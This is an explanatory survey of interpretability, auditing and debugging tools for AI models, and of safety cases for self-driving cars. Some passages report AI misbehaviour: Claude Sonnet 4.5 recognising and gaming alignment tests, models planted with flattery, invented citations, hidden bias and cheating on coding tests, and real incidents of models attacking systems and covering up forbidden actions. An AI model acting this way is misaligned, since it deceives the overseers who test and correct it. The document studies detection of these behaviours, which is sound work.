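*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's existing alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

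Adding a direction gives weaker evidence about the cause of a fault than removing one, because adding a "Russian" direction to any prompt may well make the model write in Russian, even if the original fault had another cause. Any large addition can also disturb the model, so the engineer should compare the result with the effect of adding random directions of the same size. The pairs of prompts may also differ in ways she did not intend, in which case v represents more than its name suggests, as with a leaky concept score.

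### Descriptions in words

Anthropic acknowledges that trained researchers have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders carefully. Its newer tool produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives h and writes a description of it. The other, cut off at the layer that h came from, reads only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction ĥ, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

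FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An engineer clicks on a token and reads a few short paragraphs describing the activations there. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line included the word "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. To test this, the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines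 were odd.

The reward depends on reconstruction, so a false description can still be rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often got the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a king who did not appear in a passage about his dynasty. The researchers put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

The critique *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how far this problem goes by changing the descriptions Claude writes for the start of the tool's training. The researchers told Claude to make them false. The tool trained this way for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, still explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained normally. But only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. One likely reason the variance explained fell so little is that even the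 false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, and the paragraph about the last word contributes most to the reconstruction.

Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. According to the critique, 64% of its claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about people and other entities and 24% of its claims about details. An engineer could reasonably use it to get ideas, but would need other evidence before acting on a detail from it.

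Example texts that activate a direction are easier to check than descriptions of the direction. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a language model to write texts that produce activations pointing in a given direction. An engineer can run the original model on such a text and measure whether the activations point that way. The texts activated 89% of the sparse-autoencoder features that Feng had held out from training. This test confirms what a direction responds to, but the engineer would still have to steer with the direction to learn whether it affects the model's answer.

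### Do the tools help an investigator?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help someone find a fault they know nothing about. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flattered every user, for example, while others invented citations about AI safety or subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Asking a model about its planted behaviour rarely produced an admission.

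The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten possible behaviours, and a run succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran each of the 13 configurations 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

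The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needed only black-box access. It used a second language model to write many fragments of text, which the investigated model continued as ordinary text instead of answering as an assistant. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. These techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

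The five white-box tools were the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Their average effect depended on how the model had learned its behaviour and how strongly it resisted disclosing that behaviour.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Resistance to admitting it | Effect of white-box tools on success |
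|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Lower | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Sample conversations | Lower | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing it | Higher | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Sample conversations | Higher | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder added little in any group. Steering towards honesty was harmful, with a success rate of 22.3% across all models.

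Much of the gain in the first group may come from a few models. One of its 14 models criticised AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. Chat alone revealed this behaviour in one of 16 runs, the sparse autoencoder in eight and the activation oracle in 14. Two of the black-box tools revealed it in 15. The activation oracle's 13 extra successes over chat alone add 5.8 percentage points to its success rate for the whole group (13 of 224 runs). The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others from the two groups with lower resistance, to develop the tools.

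### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence in separate tests but did not make the agent more successful.

Agents often used tools poorly or ignored them. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Another tool let the agent choose the first words of the model's reply, but the agent often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

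A tool can also distract its user. Agents given summaries of conversations from an earlier automated audit questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they did not have, and agents then investigated the false confessions. In the first group, the agent scored 5 points lower with the summaries and 11 points lower with honesty steering.

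An agent may read the right evidence without thinking of the right explanation, since it is easier to recognise that a clue fits a hypothesis than to come up with the hypothesis. One model was meant to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features closely related to this fault, which represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for cheating.

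The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and the much more capable models released since might overcome some of these problems. The faults were also planted. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activations, so faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may be harder to read. All the main results come from versions of a single model, and finding a behaviour earned full credit whether or not the finding would have helped anyone repair the behaviour.

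### A second benchmark

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested similar tools on a simpler task. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. For example, a model deciding whether to buy a car might consider only its colour and horsepower.

The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. It then wrote the rule it thought the model followed, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. Some models had learned to explain their true rule, some to explain a false one, and some to give no explanation. The table shows the average accuracy of these predictions.

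| Information in addition to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Like AuditBench, Pando found no reliable benefit from the logit lens or sparse autoencoders. It did find a small but consistent gain from gradient attribution, which AuditBench did not test. Gradient attribution measures how much the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores changes with each field, much as a gradient map does for pixels. When the model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked best.

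A simple program given only the ten examples and the fact that every rule was a decision tree reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, which puts the gain from gradients in perspective. In practice, an engineer rarely knows what form a rule takes, so gradients may be more useful than this comparison suggests. RelP was much better at identifying which fields mattered than at improving predictions, because the investigator still had to work out the exact thresholds.

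Zhong and colleagues then examined what each tool measured. They gave every field an importance score and calculated how much of the variation in the scores was explained by the field's identity and how much by whether the rule used it. For the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47% of the variation, and whether the rule used it explained only another 2%. For RelP, the figures were 3% and 56%. A car's colour is easy to read in the activations because the model has to represent its input, whether or not colour affects the decision, so an engineer who saw "colour" in the logit lens would learn little about the rule.

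The small models, simple rules and neatly labelled fields should have made the task easier than finding real faults, which seldom depend on such fields. A coding agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways of improving the investigator, and raised its accuracy by only one or two points over RelP.

### Defects that laboratories have traced

The example of an assistant that answers English prompts in Russian is based on a real case. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations in five such conversations. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on subtle, misleading cues that the user's first language was not English. References to the language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote anything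 in it.

One of the prompts mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause of the Russian answer. When the researchers changed the word to champagne, the model still answered in Russian, so vodka was not the only cause. The descriptions led them to search the training data, where they found malformed examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could learn to detect signs of translation in an English prompt and answer in the prompt's likely original language.

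In this case the descriptions only had to suggest where to look. The researchers could inspect the training examples directly, so it didn't matter much if some details in the descriptions were false. Retraining without the malformed pairs would be the strongest test of the diagnosis.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method that OpenAI uses to find the features behind an unwanted answer. It starts with two answers from the same model to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. For each feature, it then estimates how much less likely the unwanted answer would be if the feature were only as strong as it is on average:

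δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here, a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how the answer's loss, the negative logarithm of its probability, changes with the activation. If g·d is −0.3 and (a − ā)·d is 2, then δ is 0.6, and the answer would be about 55% as likely without the feature (e^−0.6). The researchers average δ over the prompt and subtract the same quantity for the acceptable answer. They use this shortcut because they typically work with 2 million features and cannot rerun the model for each one. The shortcut can be inaccurate where the gradient changes quickly.

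They tried this on two models and checked the 100 top-scoring features in each by steering. The first had learned from inaccurate health information and then misbehaved more broadly. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the top 100 included more features that could change the behaviour than a list of the features whose activity differed most from a normal model's.

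The same feature ranked highest for both models. It responds to heated political writing, and the researchers call it "provocative". Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. An engineer could monitor or suppress such a feature, but she could not use it to identify which training examples to correct. In the first case, the researchers already knew the cause because the model had been deliberately trained on bad health information.

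Engineers can also search the training data for faults before anyone reports a failure. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used sparse-autoencoder features to look for accidental patterns in the data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model. One such pattern was that maths prompts in a special format triggered the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the model's answers. Unlike a keyword search, features can group prompts by properties that nobody thought to search for.

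### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it now concentrates on problems like these. The team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

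One main reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other main reason is a growing need to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what information led to the model's decision, and its written reasoning may leave that out.

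The team now focuses on monitoring models for misalignment they do not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect a model's activations is more urgent because models' reasoning is becoming less readable.

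## From a located fault to a working repair

Once Anthropic's researchers had traced Claude's Russian answers to badly translated training examples, the repair was fairly obvious. They could correct or delete the examples and train again. After most diagnoses, the repair is less obvious. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) defines debugging deep-learning models as both finding and fixing errors in a model's architecture, behaviour or training data. The diagnosis has to show which of these to change.

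### What the diagnosis must specify

If the training data are at fault, the engineer has to know whether examples are missing or mislabelled. New photographs won't help much while thousands of old ones still have reflections labelled as people. She also has to choose contrasting examples. If she adds only pictures of empty wet roads at sunset, the detector may learn that such roads never have people on them and start missing real pedestrians there. Even when HUDD picks the images, people have to label them correctly.

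A repair can also cause new errors on other inputs. Suppose again that wet roads in low sun make up 1% of the images, and that the detector errs on 50% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Retraining cuts the first rate to 10% but doubles the second to 1%. The overall error rate then rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, even though the detector makes fewer errors on the images the engineer targeted. She has to retest the conditions the detector already handled well, in addition to the one she tried to fix.

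Sometimes the test is broken. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a small language model that failed to produce correctly formatted tool calls. The diagnosis was that the model gave the format almost no probability, so repeating similar examples would not help, but examples in varied contexts and a higher learning rate might. On eight new prompts, the repaired model made the right call in the seven cases that needed one and made no call in the eighth. An earlier training recipe had scored zero out of eight, but the test program deleted the special markers around each call before scoring, so even a perfect call would have counted as missing.

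To repair a fault in the architecture or code, engineers have to trace it to a particular operation or setting. If an engineer shrank the camera images to save computing time, training on more photographs will not restore the lost pixels. Returning to full-size images may make the car drive worse at first if the motion predictor has adapted to the detector that used the smaller ones.

A guard leaves the component unchanged and limits the damage its errors can do. For example, the planner might brake hard for a "pedestrian" box only if another sensor also detects something solid. The diagnosis then has to specify a condition that the car can check while driving. Guards can block correct outputs. Uber's one-second delay on hard braking also applied when the pedestrian was real. Guards can also hide a fault, as when a backup system stopped Motional's car for cyclists that its planner ignored.

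### Removing a concept and retraining

If a model has a concept layer, a person can repair a single answer by correcting a concept score. Lee and colleagues mention a model that assessed arthritis in knee X-rays better after experts made such edits. But Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that the flaw stays in the model and will cause the same mistake on new images, so their method changes the model itself.

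A person reviews the concepts the model has learned and flags those unrelated to the task, such as "beach" in a model that tells waterbirds from landbirds. The method then deletes the flagged concepts. Deleting them may not be enough, because other concepts can carry some of the same information, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concepts may have little else to base its predictions on.

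The retraining step, CBDebug, scores every training image for the flagged concepts. It then weights the images so that those concepts no longer predict the label. To find the weights, it makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled and trains a classifier to tell real combinations of concepts and label from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is:

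u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 of them in front of water, and 50 landbirds, 45 of them in front of land. Shuffling the labels produces about 25 images of each combination. For a waterbird in front of water, η is 25/70 and the weight is 0.56. For a waterbird in front of land, η is 25/30 and the weight is 5. After weighting, each of the four combinations has a total weight of 25, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

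Training now depends heavily on a few images, since each of the five waterbirds on land counts five times. CBDebug therefore also alters some of the low-weight images. For example, it might blend bamboo into an image of a waterbird at sea and keep the label "waterbird".

Enouen and Galhotra used four datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background. In MetaShift, which contains cats and dogs, it is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. In CelebA, gender predicts hair colour, and in ISIC, pictures of skin lesions contain distractions such as rulers and ink marks. Six computer science graduate students flagged concepts on Waterbirds and MetaShift for two models: PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are words. The table shows each model's average accuracy on the group where it was least accurate.

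| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removal alone hurt Post-hoc CBM, probably because it started with only 10 to 30 concepts. Ordinary retraining brought the shortcut back through other concepts. On Waterbirds, the original model had relied on "beach", "sea" and "harbor", and the retrained one used "water" and "bamboo".

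CBDebug improved accuracy on the worst group in all four cases, but on the task with two kinds of bird it reached only 51.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. That result also had a standard deviation of 16 points between sessions. Weighting the images without altering any did slightly better on that task, at 55.6%.

GPT-3.5 also flagged concepts for Post-hoc CBM on all four datasets. On CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The repaired model misclassified some people whom the original had classified correctly. The worst-group figure alone would not show this loss, and whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

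The students had an easier task than an engineer facing an unknown fault. Their instructions explained shortcuts, using the example of wolves in snow, and the researchers had put likely shortcuts into the word-based model's list. Even so, average agreement between students judging the same word-based model was only 51% on Waterbirds and 45% on MetaShift. The method also treats a flagged concept as irrelevant to every class, so it does not directly handle a concept that is a shortcut for wolves but a fair clue for another animal.

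### Diagnosing faults inside a transformer

*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fault in the code of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A function merged three layers into a single faster one but left the originals in place. Fine-tuning then adjusted the originals, which no longer affected the output. The model's behavior didn't change, and no error message appeared.

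Their tool, DEFault++, diagnoses such faults from measurements made during training, such as how widely attention spreads and how much each layer's weights change. It first checks whether there is a fault and, if so, assigns it to one of 12 categories. Most categories correspond to a component, such as the attention mask, which controls which tokens a token may draw on. The tool then selects, from 45 root causes, the one whose known examples have the most similar measurements on average. It uses a graph of the transformer's data flow to combine evidence from connected components.

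The researchers inserted faults into seven small models to get labelled examples. They trained each faulty version five times alongside a healthy one with the same random seeds, and kept the fault only if performance was worse all five times. A harmless change would pass this test by luck once in 32 tries. The test excluded 1,318 of 4,096 faults, presumably including many of the subtlest, so the results describe faults with a fairly clear effect.

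DEFault++ detected faults with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall (maximum 1), of 0.83 in models that classify text and 0.91 in models that generate it. The best earlier tool scored 0.57 and 0.70. In identifying both the category and the root cause of a fault, DEFault++ scored about 0.85 for classifying models and 0.87 for generating models.

Half of the runs in this benchmark were faulty, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. The published precision and recall for text classifiers imply that about 21% of healthy runs set off an alarm. If only one run in ten were faulty, roughly 69% of the alarms would be false.

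Jahan and colleagues also reproduced 11 real faults from public code repositories. DEFault++ detected eight and categorized all eight correctly, but found the root cause of only four. One of the faults it missed crashed the program before there was anything to measure.

### How 21 developers chose repairs

They then asked 21 people with experience with transformers to choose repairs for four of the real faults. Each person saw two faults with the usual logs and metrics, and two with the DEFault++ diagnosis as well.

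| Fault | Root cause in the diagnosis | Right repair without DEFault++ | Right repair with DEFault++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Correct | 8 of 12 (67%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Token positions | Wrong | 4 of 9 (44%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Cache of earlier tokens | Wrong | 7 of 12 (58%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Type of attention | Wrong | 5 of 9 (56%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| All four | | 24 of 42 (57%) | 35 of 42 (83%) |

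A diagnosis can evidently be useful even when it names the wrong root cause. DEFault++ attributed the cache fault to outdated entries, but the program computed attention before adding the current token to the cache. Both explanations lead a developer to the code that updates the cache. The paper reports that the largest gains came from two faults whose root causes DEFault++ misidentified, the token position and cache faults. But its figures show a larger gain for the attention mask fault, the only one diagnosed fully correctly, than for the cache fault.

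Participants selected a repair instead of writing one, so knowing the right component may have been enough to rule out most of the wrong choices. All four diagnoses named the right component, so the study did not test what happens when the tool points a developer to the wrong one. The results for the fourth fault give some reason to worry, because average confidence rose from 3.3 to 4.1 on a five-point scale while accuracy rose by only 11 points.

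### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Choosing the right repair from a description is still some way from making a system work. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to measure the repaired system directly. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, concerns reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward. The researchers would break such an agent on purpose, then give a language-model coding agent its code, its weights and one explanation tool, and ask for a repair. The repair score is:

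score = (P_after − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

P measures how well the agent being repaired performs its task. Suppose a traffic-light controller lets 1,000 cars an hour through a junction when it works properly and 600 when it is broken. If the coding agent uses an explanation tool to bring it back to 900, it has recovered 300 of the 400 cars an hour that were lost, for a score of 0.75.

Only part of that score is due to the tool. If the coding agent reaches 800 without the tool, this no-explanation baseline scores 0.5, so the tool contributed 0.25. Because training results vary, Rachum and colleagues plan at least six attempts with each tool on each fault.

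If another tool leads to a repair that lets only 560 cars through, the score is −0.1. The main version of the score is limited to the range 0 to 1, so this repair would get 0, the same as one that changed nothing. The benchmark will therefore also report the score without these limits. In a further comparison, the coding agent gets a plain description of the fault. If its repair still scores only 0.9, the missing 0.1 reflects the difficulty of the repair, not the diagnosis.

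The August 2026 paper proposes a design but reports no results, and none seem to have appeared by early December. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*. They used the same formula on vision models, planting faults that can arise when a model moves to a new system, such as reversed colour channels. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 then had to work out what was wrong, if anything, and edit the weights.

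The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models, counting a score of at least 0.8 as a repair, and left all 21 healthy ones alone. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs with a correct diagnosis and in none of the 13 with a wrong one. The link between diagnosis and repair is this close partly because most of these faults can be reversed exactly. An engineer who knows that a converter flipped part of the network can flip it back, but there is no such operation for a shortcut.

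Li and colleagues checked whether the agent was necessary by comparing it with a script they wrote afterwards, when they knew the kinds of fault. The script repaired 30 of 48 models, and the agent repaired 33. On five kinds of fault the script did not cover, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired four. The study did not compare explanation tools.

### How an accurate explanation can do harm

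Rachum and colleagues predict that, for at least one fault, some tool will lead to worse repairs than no tool. They expect this when a tool confidently reports a real symptom that did not cause the failure.

One of their planned faults shows how this might happen. An agent collects treasures on a grid. Large treasures are worth 10 and small ones 1. The fault lowers the agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3, so a reward n steps away counts for only 0.3ⁿ of its value. A small treasure one step away counts as 0.3, and a large one four steps away as 0.08.

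A tool could truthfully report that the agent prefers small treasures. A coder who took this for the cause might raise the value of large treasures to 40. The agent would then go for a large treasure four steps away, which counts as 0.32, but not for one five steps away, which counts as 0.10, so the repair would work only in some layouts. Without the tool, the coder might have read through the settings and noticed the discount factor of 0.3.

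AuditBench's investigators likewise wasted effort on misleading output from their tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found something similar with faults nobody had planted. They collected examples of odd behaviour from language models and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

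They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Claude saw either the transcript alone or the transcript plus one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or natural-language descriptions of activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. Some of their outputs were useful, but others misled it. The descriptions nearly always covered both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The experiment measured prediction, so it doesn't show whether the same tools would help with a repair.

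### What an explanation is worth to a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman's *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value by how much it improves the user's decisions. Calculating this requires specifying what might be true, how likely each possibility is, what actions the user can take and how much each action would be worth in each case.

Suppose an engineer has time to repair either the detector or the motion predictor. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the detector is at fault, so without help she repairs the detector, for an expected value of 0.6. A tool names the faulty component correctly 80% of the time, whichever one is at fault. If she follows it, her expected value is 0.8, so the tool is worth 0.2.

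Now suppose she has good reason to be 90% sure that the detector is at fault. Even if the tool points to the predictor, the detector is still the more likely fault, because the chance that the detector is faulty and the tool is wrong (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) is higher than the chance that the predictor is faulty and the tool is right (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The tool should never change her choice, so it adds no value. If she always follows it, her expected value falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

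Guo and colleagues separate what an ideal reasoner could gain from what people actually gain. They prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. People benefit from it only because they can't extract everything from the input themselves. A team can estimate the ideal gain before testing a tool on anyone, and if it is close to zero, there is little reason to build the tool. In an example about whether to order a biopsy, having all the information about the patient would raise the expected value of an ideal doctor's decision by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter.

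They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people used a model's predictions to help spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that seemed to influence the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Researchers who compared the highlights only with no explanation would have attributed all 10 points to them, although most of the gain may have come from something else, such as closer reading. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. For beer reviews, the four kinds of explanation lowered accuracy by 0 to 2 points.

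In a third test, a language model simulated an auditor deciding whether another model had trained on toxic comments. It saw one to five features from a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal auditor could use, but they improved the simulated auditor's accuracy by only 2 points. Five features improved it by 4. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest training users to read such features better.

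## What explanations contribute to a safety case

Once engineers have repaired the detector, someone has to decide whether the car is safe enough to carry passengers. Developers often support this decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The use matters because a car that is safe enough in a dry city may not be safe enough on foggy mountain roads. *Explainability* (Omeiza and Kunze) lists UL 4600 as a standard that takes this approach to self-driving cars.

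A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in this city by day", and divides it into narrower, testable claims. One might be that the car does not brake hard for reflections. The evidence could be a test of 3,000 scenes without a false stop. The team must then argue that this evidence supports the claim because the scenes resemble the roads where the car will drive and the software in the car is the version they tested. A reviewer can accept the test result and still reject the case because one of these statements is false.

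### An argument for a stop-sign detector

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, builds a safety argument for a component that detects stop signs on British roads. An analysis of the whole vehicle first sets a limit on how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then use the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to turn this limit into a requirement for the detector. It must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

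They then combine this with requirements on false detections and position into a single accuracy score, which must be at least 0.90 in rain, fog and glare. These conditions determine which images the team needs. Its images came from Germany, so it removed signs that British roads don't have. It also had too few images of heavy rain, so it generated more. People who had not developed the detector assembled the images for the final test. The score stayed at 0.90 or above until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale.

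The argument can fail at any of these steps. Suppose the car passes 100 stop signs and its camera records each one in 20 frames. A detector could meet the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames by missing every sign once, or by missing five signs in all 20 frames, in which case the car would drive past those five. Counting the misses for each sign would distinguish the two cases, and an explanation might show what the five missed signs have in common.

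### Where explanations can enter

An explanation can reveal a hazard that nobody had listed, as a low cyclist score did for Motional's planner. It needs little proof for this purpose, because if it is wrong, engineers lose a few days investigating and the car is no less safe. An explanation used to dismiss a hazard needs far more proof, because a mistake could put an unsafe car on the road.

Explanations can also help to define unsafe input conditions. Hawkins notes that under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, developers must report when a component meets its safety requirements for only part of its input range. The team responsible for the whole vehicle can then restrict where the car drives or add a safeguard. To do so, the team needs a condition it can act on, rather than a folder of 40 failed images. For example, a car can check for "wet roads with the sun within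 ten degrees of the horizon" using its rain sensor, its position and the time.

After a repair, the safety case might include the claim that bright streaks no longer produce "pedestrian" boxes. The explanation supplies the suspected cause, and an intervention test, such as pasting streaks into photographs of empty roads, provides the evidence.

The same explanation suggests further tests. If the cause was the streak and not the water, sunlit tram rails or a glass door might also make the car brake. A tester who knew only that the failures happened on wet roads would have no reason to try dry tram rails.

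### What standards and guidance ask for

The main standards and guidance differ in how much they ask developers to explain. ISO 21448 covers vehicle functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends it to AI. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has published a concept paper on machine learning. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is the English version of an assessment catalogue for developers and auditors from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS.

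| Document | Status | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Numerical targets for each hazard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | A safety argument for each project |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2, March 2024; proposed Issue 3, June 2026 | Evidence of sound training, plus explanations that meet documented needs |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | German edition 2021, English 2023 | Tested explanation methods wherever a lack of transparency could do significant harm |

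*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) points out that ISO 21448 requires a numerical acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard but gives no specific guidance on designing AI functions. Developers must therefore decide whether they need explanations to meet the targets. When the review appeared, no standard explicitly covered AI that learns to drive from data.

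ISO/PAS 8800 has since filled that gap, though with principles more than detailed rules. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for one document to specify in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. None of the requirements that Hawkins restates calls for an explanation tool, but one requires developers to trace each refined safety requirement either to a need of the vehicle or to a possible root cause of the component's weaknesses. An explanation tool could help find such causes. In the draft that ISO circulated in August 2024, saliency maps (another name for attribution maps) and "interpretable latent features" appear as headings in an informative annex, which offers guidance that developers need not follow to conform.

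EASA asks for more in its concept paper. A company seeking approval must identify everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, such as engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and then document methods that meet those needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that unintended behaviour is absent. The last is a lot to expect of any explanation tool, since failing to find a behaviour does not prove that it is absent.

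EASA also puts explanation after learning assurance, its term for the planned work of finding and correcting errors in how a model learned. It considers explanation impractical without confidence in the model's performance. Some of its other explainability objectives would be useful even to a team that distrusts every attribution map. These are to check that inputs stay within the conditions the system was designed for, report confidence in each output, and record enough data to reconstruct what happened.

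These objectives are guidance, and EASA does not present them as definitive. Issue 2 covers only models that stop learning before approval and excludes reinforcement learning. The proposed third issue, which EASA opened to comment for ten weeks, adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. A separate proposal from November 2025 would turn AI trustworthiness into detailed specifications under the EU's AI Act. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal would link these specifications to existing aviation rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the third issue and the specifications as proposals.

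The Fraunhofer catalogue comes closest to the debugging work engineers do with these tools. It suggests an interactive display for finding weaknesses in complex models. This method starts from a single failure, whereas clustering needs many. In the catalogue's example, a detector misses a pedestrian wearing a red sweater. An expert marks the pedestrian in the display, which searches the dataset for similar images. The expert then measures how well the detector does on those images.

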